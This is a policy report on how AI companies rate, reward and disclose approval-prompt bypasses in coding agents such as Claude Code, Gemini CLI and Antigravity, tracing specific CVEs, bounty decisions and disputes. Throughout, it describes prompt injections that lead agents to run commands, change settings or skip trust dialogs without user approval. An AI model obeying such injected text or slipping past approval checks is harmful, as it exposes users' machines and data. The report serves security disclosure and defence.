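# How AI companies rate, pay for and disclose approval bypasses in coding agents

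## How a reported approval bypass becomes a rated and published vulnerability

A coding agent is a program in which a large language model reads and edits a project's files and runs commands on a user's computer. Well-known examples are Claude Code from Anthropic, Gemini CLI from Google, Copilot from GitHub and its owner Microsoft, Codex from OpenAI, Amazon Q Developer from Amazon Web Services (AWS), and the editor Cursor. The commands usually run with the user's access rights, so an agent that can run a test suite can also delete a folder or upload a password file. Vendors therefore have the agent show an approval prompt, which asks the user for permission, before it runs a command or changes a protected file. An approval bypass is a flaw that lets an agent act without showing a required approval prompt.

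Researchers have reported many approval bypasses since 2025. Vendors gave some of them maximum severity scores, paid small sums for others, rejected others and fixed some without announcing it. Different people decide these outcomes at different stages of handling a report.

### When the agent asks

According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code in Manual mode starts with permission only to read. It asks before editing a file, running tests or executing a command, and the user can approve the action once or allow it from then on.

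Coding agents are allowed to run many commands without asking, and a list of such commands is called an allowlist. The vendor supplies a built-in allowlist of commands it considers harmless, such as the one that lists the files in a folder. Users can add to it by answering "allow from then on" or by writing a rule. Anthropic presents user allowlists as a remedy for prompt fatigue, the tendency of people who approve harmless commands all day to stop reading them.

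A user can also switch to an auto-approve mode, in which the agent skips some or all approval prompts. Claude Code has one that approves file edits and a fixed set of file commands inside the project folder. In Microsoft's editor VS Code, Copilot has settings that skip all ordinary confirmation prompts. Even on manual permissions, Copilot can take some actions without a prompt because rules, saved approvals and runtime decisions can allow them, according to VS Code's documentation.

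It has recently become harder to tell a user's choice from a vendor's default. In Claude Code's "auto mode", a second model reviews actions in place of the user and blocks those it classifies as unsafe. Anthropic has made this the starting mode for interactive sessions in the terminal and in VS Code. A command that ran without a prompt is therefore weak evidence of a bypass by itself. Whoever assesses the report also has to establish which mode the agent was in, what the allowlist contained, and what the user could expect from the vendor's documentation.

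Workspace trust is a separate, earlier check in which the user decides whether to trust a project folder before code in it may run. Claude Code shows a trust dialog when a user starts it in a new folder. In VS Code, once the user trusts a project, the tool servers configured in it (programs that give the agent extra abilities) can start without another trust prompt.

These checks matter more for a language model than for an ordinary program because of prompt injection, in which the model follows instructions hidden in a file, web page or tool result as if the user had given them. For example, a developer might ask an agent to fix a bug in a downloaded project, where a comment in one of the files tells the agent to do something else. The model receives both the request and the comment as text, and it cannot reliably tell whose instructions it should follow. An approval prompt limits the damage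 because ordinary code in the agent holds the command until a person approves it, without relying on the model's judgement. VS Code's documentation likewise says that instructions guide the model but "aren't an enforcement boundary".

An approval bypass removes the human check when the model may be following instructions from someone other than the user. Most attackers would first have to get the model to read their text, though, and vendors and researchers disagree about how much that precondition should count against a report.

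### From submission to fix

The CVE Program's *Claude Code echo command allowed bypass of user approval prompt* (2025), for example, describes a command parsing error that let an untrusted command run without the confirmation prompt. To exploit it reliably, an attacker had to be able to add untrusted content to the model's context window.

A researcher who finds an approval bypass first chooses where to report it. A bug bounty programme pays for valid vulnerability reports under published rules, while a vulnerability disclosure programme accepts reports but need not pay for them. OpenAI (2025), in its policy on vulnerability identifiers, mentions a possible reward only for reports that came through its bounty programme. Vendors may also run different programmes for software security and model behaviour, and an approval bypass can involve both. OpenAI's policy excludes misbehaviour of the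 model itself, such as jailbreaks, while its separate safety bounty covers prompt injection by third parties. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks* quotes the company as saying that its teams may reroute reports between the programmes. A report that starts with an injected instruction and ends with an unapproved command could plausibly fall under either programme.

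The vendor's security staff, or staff of the bounty platform it uses, then triage the report by trying to reproduce the flaw and judging whether it has any security impact. OpenAI aims to acknowledge a report within three business days but sets no deadline for this judgement. A triager who decides that the behaviour is intended, or that the user accepted the risk, can close the report. Triagers on bounty platforms often close such reports as informative, a status for reports judged to show no security impact that needs action. A report closed this way normally gets no severity rating, payment or public notice, even if the triager was mistaken.

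Triage teams are also under strain. Silvanovich (2026) writes in *Policy and Disclosure* that Project Zero, Google's team for finding flaws in its own and other companies' software, now finds several vulnerabilities a week in targets where it once found a few a year. Epoch AI, a research group, counted more than 3.5 times as many high- and critical-severity vulnerabilities in June 2026 as in the record month before April. That count covers published vulnerabilities across all software, so it only indirectly measures the load on any one vendor's triage team.

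A report that survives triage gets a rating, or more exactly several.

| Rating | Who sets it | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Internal priority | The vendor's security or engineering team | How soon the vendor means to work on the flaw |
| Severity label | The vendor | How much harm the flaw could do, in a word such as "high" |
| CVSS score | The publisher of the advisory or CVE record; others can add their own | Technical severity, from 0 to 10 |
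| Bounty tier | The vendor, under its bounty rules | How much the vendor pays for a report of this kind |

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) uses a formula to turn judgements about a flaw into a score from 0 to 10. The scorer judges, for example, whether an attacker can reach the flaw over a network and whether the victim has to do anything. The Claude Code flaw got 8.7, which counts as high. The US cybersecurity agency CISA then added its own assessment to the CVE Program's record, under a different scheme. It recorded no exploitation, judged the attack not automatable and rated the technical impact as total. The two entries are compatible, but an administrator who sorts by signs of attack could reasonably leave until next week a flaw that sorting by score would put near the top of the list.

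The other ratings can diverge in the same way. A severe flaw in a product outside the bounty's scope may earn nothing. A less severe flaw may be fixed first because its finder is about to publish. Vendors told Project Zero they feared that tighter deadlines would have this effect, with engineers fixing bugs that had a deadline before worse bugs that had none. Silvanovich also points out that severity measures what a flaw would do to users and doesn't affect whether attackers will find it. A vendor that ranks its repairs by severity is deciding which risks its users will bear while they wait for the remaining fixes.

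The vendor decides whether to pay a bounty and how much. OpenAI, for example, makes rewards subject to its "published rules and discretion". A vendor can accept a finding and fix the flaw but still decide that the category does not qualify for payment, so a small bounty is weak evidence that the vendor thought the flaw harmless.

The vendor's engineers then write the fix. They may block the reported bypass but miss a related one, which can count as a new vulnerability with its own identifier. The vendor and the reporter may also disagree about whether a bug is fixed, and Project Zero often has to write to a vendor several times about a single bug before they agree that it is.

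### Who assigns the CVE

A CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number is a public identifier for one vulnerability. An authorised numbering body, often the vendor itself or the code-hosting platform GitHub, issues it. GitHub reserved CVE-2025-54795 for the Claude Code flaw on 29 July 2025 and published the record on 5 August. Anthropic did not become a numbering body until 28 July 2026, according to *Anthropic’s CNA Designation Marks the Industrialization of Vulnerability Discovery* (Callahan, 2026). OpenAI had that role by November 2025.

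The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) give the right of first refusal to the CNA whose scope best fits the product, usually the vendor. Anyone who wants a CVE ID must ask that CNA first. If it refuses, the next step depends on whether the flaw is already public.

If the flaw is public and the vendor declines to assign a number or stays silent for 72 hours, a supervising organisation called a Root must decide whether a vulnerability exists. If the Root finds one, it must direct another body to assign a number within 72 hours of learning of the refusal. The vendor has more control if the flaw is still private. If it finds no vulnerability, the researcher can use only the dispute procedure. If it admits the vulnerability but declines to number it, the researcher can still get a number from a numbering body of last resort. According to VulDB's *CVE Numbering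 Authority*, that vulnerability database asks the vendor first and continues with the request itself if the vendor rejects or disputes it.

The outcome therefore depends largely on what counts as a vulnerability, and both sides can cite the CVE Program's rules. The program's definition includes any behaviour that allows "the violation of an explicit or implicit security policy", which fits a command that runs without a promised approval prompt fairly well. The bodies that assign CVE numbers may not refuse one merely because the technology is artificial intelligence, and they should lean towards assigning one when they cannot reach a clear decision. They should also treat surprising or poorly documented default settings as vulnerabilities.

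A vendor inclined to refuse can point out that a well-documented change from the default settings by an authorised user should not count as a vulnerability. That covers many cases in which the user had turned on an auto-approve mode. The ability to get around "inherently imperfect detection or exploit mitigation techniques" should not count either, and a vendor might describe a filter for dangerous commands that way. But this second exclusion has an exception for a specific vulnerability in how the vendor implemented the technique, and a parsing error like the one in Claude Code looks like a clear example.

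Most of these provisions use the word "should", which in the rulebook means a recommendation. A vendor that assigns CVEs to its own flaws can therefore set a higher bar, as OpenAI has. OpenAI generally assigns CVEs for flaws in software it distributes, but not for flaws on its own servers. It requires a flaw to be exploitable and "important", and excludes misconfigurations, informational findings and defence-in-depth fixes, which are repairs to a second layer of protection behind the main one. Whether an approval bypass gets a CVE can therefore depend on whether the approval prompt counts as the main layer or the second.

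The current rules took effect on 25 August 2026, after many of the decisions in the record. They introduced the present wording of the sentence on imperfect mitigations and of a requirement that every numbering body offer a way to request a CVE without accepting terms that restrict disclosure. A body whose only channel imposes such terms now loses its right of first refusal.

### Advisories and publication dates

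A security advisory is a vendor's public notice that names a flaw, the affected versions and the fix. For users whose copy updates itself, it mostly explains a fix they already have. But many copies do not update themselves, because companies keep tools at a tested version or because the agent is part of a system image that nobody has rebuilt for months. The people who manage those machines learn from the advisory that Claude Code below version 1.0.20 has the flaw and that 1.0.20 fixes it, and scanning software can use the CVE to find old copies. Without an advisory, administrators might not realize that the update fixes a security flaw, and could postpone it.

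The patch gap is the time between the release of a fix and its installation. Silvanovich argues that attackers with language models can now work out a flaw from its patch almost at once, which makes this gap more dangerous. It also makes it harder to defend silent fixes, which remove a reported flaw without an advisory, a CVE or a clear changelog entry, as a way of keeping the details from attackers.

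The researcher's public write-up usually comes last. Under coordinated disclosure, the finder reports a flaw privately and gives the vendor time to fix it before publishing. The usual limit is 90 days, a norm Project Zero did much to establish. Under its 90+30 policy, if a vendor released a fix within 90 days, Project Zero waited 30 days after the fix to publish the details. The team dropped that extra period on 13 November 2026. It now publishes 90 days after the report whether or not a fix exists, with few exceptions. The limit falls to 60 days on 2 February 2027 and to 30 days on 3 January 2028.

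Anthropic is also shortening its disclosure deadlines for flaws it finds in other people's software. *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cuts the 90-day deadline to 30 days for high- and critical-severity flaws and 45 days for the rest, for reports made from 1 January 2027. If a maintainer does not respond, Anthropic will aim to bring in an outside coordinator after 15 days. It reasons that if one model can find a flaw, another probably will too. The policy covers only flaws that Anthropic reports to others, and sets no deadline for its handling of reports about Claude Code.

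The EU's Cyber Resilience Act sets separate deadlines for reporting to authorities. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on disclosure policy, lists limits of 24 hours, 72 hours and 14 days, with reporting duties starting on 11 September 2026. For vulnerabilities, the duty covers flaws that attackers are already exploiting, so it would not apply to an approval bypass known only to its finder and the vendor.

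The 90-day disclosure deadline for such a flaw is a custom, and a researcher can enforce it only by publishing. Vendors can ask for looser terms. OpenAI, for example, sets no maximum number of days. It asks researchers to keep the details private while it works on a fix, and offers to agree on a disclosure date once a fix or sufficient mitigation is in place.

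## Google's decisions on Gemini CLI and Antigravity

Google makes two widely used coding agents. Gemini CLI, released on 25 June 2025, runs in the terminal, and Antigravity, launched on 18 November 2025, is an editor built around an agent. Researchers reported approval bypasses in each within two days of its launch. Google has often changed its initial decision on such reports. It moved one flaw from the bottom of its severity scale to near the top, and it paid a bounty for another about a month after rejecting the report.

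### Tracebit's report and the sandbox argument

The security company Tracebit reported a flaw in Gemini CLI on 27 June 2025. Gemini CLI compared commands with the user's allowlist so loosely that a harmful command could pass for one the user had already approved. The victim had to open a project containing hidden instructions and allow one harmless-looking command for the session, but did not have to turn on an auto-approve mode.

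Google rated the report P2/S4 on the day it arrived. P stands for priority and S for severity, and both scales run from 0 (most urgent or serious) to 4 (least). On 23 July Google raised the rating to P1/S1 and escalated the report to the product team. It released the fix in version 0.1.14 on 25 July, and Tracebit published its account on 28 July, as it had agreed with Google.

The report got its second rating after 26 days, and the fix followed two days later. Google's engineers may have started work before the escalation, since several other people found at least the command-matching flaw that month. Judging by Tracebit's timeline, the low first rating still looks like the main reason for the wait. Tracebit gives no reason for either rating.

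Google read a draft of Tracebit's article and replied on the day of the fix. It wrote that its security model for Gemini CLI centred on "robust, multi-layered sandboxing". A sandbox confines a program so that its commands can reach only part of the computer. Google said that Gemini CLI supports the container tools Docker and Podman as well as macOS's Seatbelt, and shows a permanent red warning to anyone who works without a sandbox. Tracebit confirmed that the warning had appeared, but said it had been working without a sandbox because Gemini CLI runs that way by default.

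New users did not have the protection Google described until they turned it on. Google's reply also fits poorly with how it handled the report. It raised the flaw's rating to S1 and repaired the approval prompt, whereas S4 would be defensible if the sandbox were the main defence and the prompt only a second layer. When Tracebit repeated the attack on the fixed version, the harmful command was plainly visible and Gemini CLI prompted the user to approve the additional programs in it.

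Tracebit mentions neither a CVE nor a reward. It says it reported the issue to Google's vulnerability disclosure programme, which may explain the lack of a reward.

### Reports that Google called intended behaviour

A researcher who publishes as xplo1t-sec reported another Gemini CLI flaw on 13 August 2025, this time to Google's bug bounty, the Vulnerability Reward Program (VRP). The flaw let a custom command, a ready-made prompt that a project can supply, run something the user had explicitly blocked. Google's panel rejected the report on 5 September, calling the behaviour intended. It reasoned that users start custom commands themselves and should review them before installing them.

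The researcher asked Google to reconsider the next day. He argued that people often download projects that already contain such commands, and that Gemini CLI's screen hid the harmful part from anyone who tried to review it. Google sent the report back to the panel on 10 September, accepted it on 7 October and paid a bounty of undisclosed size. The researcher does not report which argument persuaded the panel. The second seems stronger, because users can hardly be responsible for checking text that the approval prompt hides.

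Google gave a similar answer in February 2026 to a report about workspace trust. Once a user has trusted a project folder, Gemini CLI loads later changes to the project's settings without asking again, even if those changes start new programs. Mindgard, the security company that reported the behaviour, says in its article *Approve Once, Exploit Forever* that Google closed the report as "Won't Fix – Intended Behavior".

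Mindgard objects that a user who trusts a folder in January is judging only its contents at that time. The approval also covers later changes, including those made by a contractor who joins in July or a thief who has stolen a colleague's access token. Google could answer that developers are supposed to review changes to their own projects, but Mindgard replies that a reviewer can easily miss one altered word in a settings file and may not know that the word starts a program. Mindgard also points out that Google does not tell users in the trust dialog that they are approving all future changes. This point is hard to answer, since Google could add that explanation without changing how trust works.

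### The 10.0 advisory of April 2026

Google gave its highest known score to flaws that arise when Gemini CLI runs in headless mode, without a person present. This typically happens on a server that tests or sorts the contributions people send to a software project. No one is there to answer an approval prompt, so Gemini CLI has to rely on the allowlist and the trust setting instead.

Google published its advisory on 24 April 2026. OSV's *GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g* (2026), a copy in a public database of flaws in open-source software, describes two faults. In headless mode, Gemini CLI automatically trusted whatever folder it was working in, so a contributor's files could change its settings and run code. In auto-approve mode, it ignored the detailed allowlist in the user's settings, so allowing one harmless command in effect allowed every command.

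The second fault weakens the usual defence that someone who turns on an auto-approve mode has accepted the risk. These users had also set a list of exceptions, following Google's advice to use a strict allowlist for workflows that process issues submitted by strangers, but the list did not protect them.

The score of 10.0 reflects judgements that an attacker could exploit the flaw over a network, without an account on the target system or any action by a user, and that the damage could spread beyond Gemini CLI. These judgements are reasonable for a server that automatically reads contributions from the public.

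Google's text is much milder than its score. It says the update "harden[s]" workspace trust and allowlisting, and calls the old behaviour "potentially risky". Google also says the impact is limited to headless mode, which The Hacker News (2026) repeated. That limit is clear enough for the trust fault but less obvious for the allowlist fault, which Google describes as a property of the auto-approve mode. The allowlist would seem to have been just as useless for a developer who used that mode interactively, although the developer could have watched the commands run.

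Google fixed both faults in Gemini CLI 0.39.1 and in the test version 0.40.0-preview.3. It fixed run-gemini-cli, the packaged version that projects use on GitHub's servers, in release 0.1.22. The package fetches the newest Gemini CLI by default, but projects whose settings specified an older version had to change it themselves. Google warned that some workflows could fail silently after the update because they relied on the allowlist having no effect. All users of the GitHub package also had to review their workflows and decide whether the workflows' inputs were trustworthy.

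The advisory credits Elad Meged of Novee Security and Dan Lisichkin of Pillar Security, who reported through Google's reward programme. It gives no amounts.

The CVE came two months later. According to MITRE's *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution in Gemini CLI CI/CD Workflows* (2026), Google Cloud, which can assign CVE numbers, reserved CVE-2026-12537 on 17 June and published it on 24 June. GitHub had listed the advisory in its own database on the first day, so tools that read that database could already find old copies, while tools that rely on CVE numbers could not.

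The CVE record also covers less than the advisory. It describes only the attack through a project's settings file, which is part of the trust fault, and omits the ignored allowlist. It still credits Meged, but lists Devansh Batham instead of Lisichkin. A plausible explanation is that Lisichkin reported the allowlist fault and Google assigned a CVE only to the trust fault. If so, the allowlist fault has no CVE, even though it is the closer of the two to an approval bypass and the 10.0 score covered both.

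Google scored the CVE at 10 under CVSS version 4.0. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-12537* (2026), the entry published by Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists that score beside a 7.8 under version 3. The change of version does not explain the difference, because Google's advisory had also given a 10.0 under version 3.1. *CVE-2026-12537* from Action1, which sells patching software, lists the 7.8 and classes the attack as local. Whoever set the lower score evidently considered where Gemini CLI reads the malicious file, while Google considered where the attacker sends it from. CISA separately recorded no exploitation but judged the attack automatable, which it did not do for the Claude Code flaw.

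The April fix and the February refusal both concern workspace trust. The April fix addressed headless mode, where the software had trusted a folder on the user's behalf. In Mindgard's case, which Google refused in February, a person had trusted the folder, though perhaps only once and long ago. Google seems to consider it a vulnerability when no person has decided to trust a folder, but to hold users responsible for decisions they made themselves, even outdated ones.

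### What Google's AI reward programme covers

Google announced a dedicated AI Vulnerability Reward Program on 6 October 2025, in Kotsovinos and Flynn's *How we're securing the AI frontier* (2025). It had previously handled AI reports under its programme for abuse of its services. Google's *VRP 2025 Year in Review* says the separate programme makes the scope and reward amounts clearer to researchers. By the time of the announcement, researchers had earned more than $430,000 for flaws in Google's AI products, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*.

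The programme sorts products into three tiers.

| Tier | Products | Highest base reward |
|---|---|---|
| Flagship | AI features in Search, the core Workspace applications and the Gemini apps | $20,000 |
| Standard | AI features in AI Studio, Jules and the other Workspace applications | $15,000 |
| Other | Other AI integrations in Google products, with some exceptions | $10,000 |

In each of the first two tiers, Google pays the most for reports of attacks that change a victim's account or data. Reports of attacks that steal sensitive data earn up to $15,000 in either tier. Google can also multiply a reward, as in its other programmes, bringing the maximum for one report to $30,000, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward*.

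The programme excludes prompt injections, jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its safety rules) and alignment problems. Google considers a bounty the wrong format for "content-related issues" and asks people to report them through the product instead. The programme does cover "rogue actions", in which an attacker makes an AI system do something to the victim's account or data, and Google defines an AI issue as a flaw in which interaction with a model is integral. Google therefore probably won't pay for a prompt that only makes a model misbehave, but may pay if the same prompt leads to a security breach. A literal reading of the exclusion would rule out most approval bypasses, because nearly all of them begin with a prompt injection.

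It is less clear which tier applies to Gemini CLI and Antigravity. SecurityWeek's summary places Jules, a coding agent that runs on Google's servers, in the standard tier, but doesn't mention the other two. The AI programme does cover Antigravity, since Google has paid for at least one report about it there. The highest base reward for Antigravity would be $15,000 if Google treats it like Jules, or $10,000 if it falls in the "other" tier.

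Gemini CLI is open source, and Google has a separate reward programme for open-source software. In February 2025, four months before Gemini CLI was released, that programme's rules put active projects in a standard tier unless Google had named them elsewhere. Gemini CLI could therefore qualify under either programme. In its April advisory, Google credits the finders with reporting to the "Vulnerability Rewards Program" but does not specify which one.

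Google overhauled its bug bounty rewards in spring 2026, but *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Programs* (Paganini, 2026) describes changes only to Android, where the top reward rose to $1.5 million, and Chrome, where payments fell. Google also paid a reward in an April 2026 case involving several vendors' agents, and in July it downgraded two other reports.

### Antigravity's list of known issues

A list of known issues has mattered as much as the reward table for Antigravity. Google built the editor on technology licensed from Windsurf, an existing AI editor. Security researcher Johann Rehberger had reported flaws to Windsurf in May 2025 and later found that Antigravity had inherited several of them. He describes five problems in Embrace The Red's *Antigravity Grounded! Security Vulnerabilities in Google's Latest IDE*. By default, the model decided whether a command was safe enough to run without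 an approval prompt, and Antigravity had no approval prompt for tools from outside servers.

Google began publishing the list after researchers started to send in reports. It had two entries, one for data theft and one for running commands, both through prompt injection. Willison, a programmer who writes about AI tools, noted that listed issues could not earn a bounty, although Google was working on them. Google applied this rule to a report from Adam Swanda, telling him that the behaviour was expected or already known, and out of scope. Swanda, writing as deadbits (2025), says in *Indirect Prompt Injection in AI IDEs* that the entry Google cited described a somewhat different effect from the one he reported.

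The list lets users learn about problems before Google fixes them. It also spares Google from paying repeatedly for one flaw. But a broad entry can cover flaws that have little in common except that they start with a prompt injection, and Google decides how broad each entry is.

Mindgard's *Forced Descent* (2025) describes a dispute over this. On 19 November 2025, the day after Antigravity launched, Mindgard reported to Google that a malicious project could make the agent change Antigravity's global settings so that code ran every time Antigravity started afterwards. This worked even with the strictest settings. Google closed the report on 21 November as intended behaviour and cited the list. Mindgard replied the same day that neither entry on the list applied, and Google reopened the report.

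Mindgard had a good case because its attack worked with automatic execution switched off. The list's entry on running commands applied only if the user's settings let the agent run some commands on its own. If the user had switched automatic execution off, Google asked researchers to "please file a report".

On 25 November Mindgard noticed that Google had widened the list. The entry on data theft, which had mentioned one route, now covered "multiple vectors", including the agent's use of tools. Mindgard criticised Google for making such changes unannounced. But Mindgard thought the new wording still did not cover the flaw it had reported, so the edit is poor evidence that Google was trying to exclude its report.

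Mindgard published its account that day. Late the same day, Google replied that it had filed a bug with the product team, which would decide whether a fix was necessary. Google added that the flaw did not seem severe enough for a reward, but that the panel would look at it again. Publication may have hastened the reply, although Google had reopened the report four days earlier.

### The Antigravity flaw that Google fixed and paid for

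Lisichkin, one of the two finders in the April advisory, had more success with an Antigravity report in January 2026. Antigravity's file-search tool did not check its input properly, so the agent could use a search to run a program without an approval prompt. The attack worked with automatic execution off and in Secure Mode, the editor's most restrictive configuration.

Pillar Security's timeline, as cited by CyberScoop, dates the report to 6 January. Lisichkin's own page, *Prompt Injection leads to RCE and Sandbox Escape in Antigravity*, published under the name danusminimus, gives 7 January. Google accepted the report on 24 January, marked the flaw as fixed on 28 February and awarded a bounty on 26 March, but neither timeline gives the amount.

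Lisichkin had sent the report to the AI reward programme, and his demonstration used a direct prompt injection, in which the user types the harmful instruction. Google's acceptance supports the narrower reading of its exclusion, because the prompt only triggered the flaw, which was in ordinary code that should have checked what the model passed to it. The settings probably also contributed to the acceptance. Automatic execution was off, so the report fell within the exception Google had added to its list in November, if that wording still stood. Google could also hardly call it intended behaviour for a program to run outside the controls of a setting named Secure Mode.

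Lisichkin's page cites a CVE for an earlier flaw he found in Cursor but none for the Antigravity flaw. The Hacker News (2026) covered the Antigravity flaw in April, more than a month after the fix.

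## Anthropic's decisions on Claude Code

Anthropic usually publishes a security advisory on GitHub after it fixes an approval bypass in Claude Code, and nearly every advisory has a CVE, so its record is easier to count than Google's. But it has mostly reserved advisories for cases in which Claude Code failed to ask the user at all. When a prompt appeared but misled the user, Anthropic has tended to reject the report or fix the problem quietly. Since May 2026 it has warned researchers that it may close reports of new approval bypasses as duplicates of a planned general fix.

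### The published advisories

Elad Beber of the security company Cymulate reported CVE-2025-54795, a flaw in Claude Code. Anthropic fixed it in version 1.0.20 and published an advisory on 4 August 2025, according to GitLab's *CVE-2025-54795* (2025). GitLab scores the flaw 9.8 and OSV's *GHSA-x56v-x2h6-7j34* (2025) scores it 8.7, under different versions of CVSS.

Five weeks later Anthropic published an advisory for CVE-2025-58764, worded almost the same as the first. NVIDIA's AI Red Team had found another command that Claude Code misread and so ran without an approval prompt. OSV's *GHSA-qxfv-fcpc-w36x* (2025) lists a severity score of 8.7 and a fix in version 1.0.105. In February 2026 a third advisory, for CVE-2026-24887, described the same kind of parsing error with a different command. Anthropic seems to have fixed each case without changing how Claude Code interprets commands in general.

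CVE-2026-33068 let a malicious project switch off Claude Code's workspace trust dialog, because Claude Code read the project's own settings before determining whether to show the dialog. Anthropic fixed the flaw in version 2.1.53, and the advisory followed on 19 March 2026, according to OSV's *GHSA-mmgp-wc2j-qcv7* (2026). AI Productivity's *Claude Code Security Flaw Let Malicious Repos Bypass Trust Dialog (CVE-2026-33068)* reports a severity score of 7.7. As with the trust flaw that Google fixed in Gemini CLI a month later, the tool treated a folder as trusted without a person's approval.

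stack.watch's *Anthropic Claude Code*, a list of published vulnerabilities, has 27 CVEs for Claude Code from June 2025 to May 2026, leaving aside two for the Claude Desktop app. The table groups them by the control that failed.

| Control that failed | 2025 | January to May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Approval prompts, and limits on which files and sites Claude Code may use without asking | 6 | 5 |
| Workspace trust | 4 | 3 |
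| Deny rules, with which users forbid a command or file outright | 1 | 1 |
| The sandbox | 0 | 2 |
| Other | 1 | 4 |

About two thirds of the CVEs concern approval prompts or workspace trust, though some flaws could fit in two rows. For instance, one of the sandbox flaws also let Claude Code write a file without asking for approval.

Ecosyste.ms' *@anthropic-ai/claude-code* lists 20 advisories up to about March 2026, 18 labeled "high" severity, one "moderate" and one "low". The moderate-severity flaw let a malicious project steal a user's access keys before the user had trusted the project, and the low-severity one was a way around deny rules.

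By late November 2026 the total had reached 34 CVEs with an average score of 7.1, according to RadicalNotion.AI's *Anthropics claude-code Vulnerabilities*. Three of them had a public exploit, and none was in CISA's catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have used. The later additions include a flaw in a command for copying the model's answers, which OSV's *CVE-2026-46406* (2026) scores at only 4.4. GitLab's *CVE-2026-55607* (2026) and rulestack's *Claude Code below 2.1.251 let code in its Bash sandbox* (2026) describe two others, both sandbox flaws.

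Anthropic sometimes assigns a CVE without fully accepting the researcher's view. The security company Novee presented two flaws in Claude Code at the Black Hat conference in August 2026. eSecurity Planet's *Black Hat 2026* reports that Anthropic released several patches and assigned CVE-2026-54316. But *클로드 코드 원격실행 결함, 앤트로픽 “설계대로” 해명* (송, 2026), an article on the Korean news site Wikitree, reports that Anthropic said the software worked "as designed". The patches and the statement may concern different flaws.

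### What the advisories tell users

Anthropic repeats in many of its advisories that reliably exploiting the flaw requires "the ability to add untrusted content into a Claude Code context window". The context window is all the text the model receives at one time, including the user's request, the files it has opened and the output of its tools. The attacker therefore needs a prompt injection. Anthropic probably says "reliably" because the model could also produce the dangerous command by accident.

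Developers often meet this condition because they use coding agents largely to read code that other people wrote. Anyone who asks Claude Code to examine a stranger's contribution meets it every time, while a team that works only on its own files is less exposed. The 8.7 scores are consistent with this, since they are based on low attack complexity and no special requirements.

Anthropic includes a version of the sentence for eight of the eleven flaws in the table's first row and for none of the seven workspace trust flaws. In most of the trust cases, the harmful code could run as soon as the user started Claude Code in a malicious folder, before the model had read anything. The advisories for those flaws instead describe starting Claude Code in such a folder as the precondition.

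In a second standard passage, Anthropic tells users with automatic updates that they already have the fix and advises everyone else to update. For CVE-2025-54795, it went further and wrote that current users were unaffected because it had forced every version before 1.0.24 to update. Few makers of desktop software can force users off a vulnerable version this way, and this ability is a fair reason to consider an old Claude Code flaw less dangerous than its score suggests.

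In October 2026, Anthropic released Claude Code 2.1.288, which fixed a gap in the tool's protection against destructive deletions. When Windows Forum reported on the release in *Claude Code 2.1.288 Fixes Dangerous rm Bypass, but npm Stable Lags* (2026), the stable channel of npm, a service from which developers can install Claude Code, still offered 2.1.285. Users who had chosen this more cautious channel therefore did not yet have the security fix.

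Automatic updates also make it easier for Anthropic to disclose flaws late. Version 1.0.111 fixed both a workspace trust flaw and a flaw in the check on which websites Claude Code may visit without asking. According to stack.watch, the CVE for the first appeared in October 2025 and the CVE for the second in February 2026. For those four months, people who updated by hand had no notice of the second flaw. Anyone who had acted on the October advisory was protected from both, but only because the two fixes happened to be in the same version.

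### The deny-rule dispute of spring 2026

On 2 April 2026 the security company Adversa AI reported in *Critical Claude Code vulnerability* that Claude Code stopped enforcing deny rules when a command was very long. Claude Code showed a general approval prompt instead of blocking the command. Adversa found the flaw in source code that had leaked from Anthropic.

The leaked code included the engineers' reasoning. Checking every part of a long command had frozen the interface, so they set a limit and had Claude Code ask the user about any command that exceeded it. In a code comment, they called this a safe default: "we can't prove safety, so we prompt".

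Adversa accuses Anthropic of dropping the checks because they "cost too many tokens", the units of text by which AI companies measure and bill model use. Its evidence doesn't support this very well. The ticket it cites concerns a frozen interface, and its recommended repair describes the deny-rule check as "cheap string matching". Anthropic would gain little by skipping a check that takes so little computation, so the lapse looks more like an oversight in a performance fix. Adversa's better point is that Anthropic had already written a correct version, a newer parser in the same source code that checked deny rules first, but had not turned it on in public builds.

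The severity of the flaw depends on whether a user is present to review the command. A user at the keyboard still had to approve it, and the prompt included a notice that the command was too long to check in full. Adversa replies that agents often run unattended, and the software may then approve such a prompt automatically. Even an attentive user might approve it, because someone who has forbidden a command can reasonably assume that Claude Code would never offer to run it. Adversa acknowledged, in a passage that SecurityWeek quotes, that the model refused some obviously malicious commands, but noted that a better disguised instruction could get past the model too.

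VPNCentral's *Critical Claude Code flaw could bypass deny rules with long command chains* reports that Anthropic fixed the flaw and that it affects only older builds. Adversa evidently thought the flaw was still unfixed when it published, since it advised companies on what to do until a fix arrived. None of the CVEs on stack.watch's list describes the flaw.

That omission is odd, because Anthropic had published CVEs for two earlier ways around deny rules. Both let Claude Code open a forbidden file through a symbolic link, which is a shortcut to another file or folder. GitLab's *CVE-2026-25724* (2026) records the second, the February 2026 advisory labeled "low", so low severity cannot explain why the April flaw got no CVE. A more likely explanation is that Claude Code opened the forbidden files without asking but still asked about the long commands.

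### Prompts that mislead the user

Anthropic's handling of two other reports fits this explanation. In May 2026 Adversa reported that the approval prompt in the terminal version of Claude Code showed the name of a symbolic link but not its destination. A user could approve a change to what looked like a project file but was actually a file elsewhere on the computer. Anthropic rejected the report as out of scope. According to Adversa, Anthropic quietly changed the terminal version a few weeks later to show the real destination.

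Another researcher then reported the same problem in Claude Code's extension for VS Code, which has more than 30 million installations. *클로드 코드 VS코드 확장, 승인 창에 심볼릭 링크 목적지 안 보여줘* (송, 2026) reported on 17 November that Anthropic had closed that report as informative. Anthropic reportedly said that the approval prompt is itself a sufficient safeguard and that the details shown in it are not part of the security control. It added that symbolic links lie outside the threats Claude Code's permission system is meant to address. The researcher said the extension still had the problem in version 2.1.322.

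The researcher replied that Anthropic's public bounty rules contain no such exclusion. He also asked why Claude Code requests approval for these links if a user who opens a folder has already trusted everything in it.

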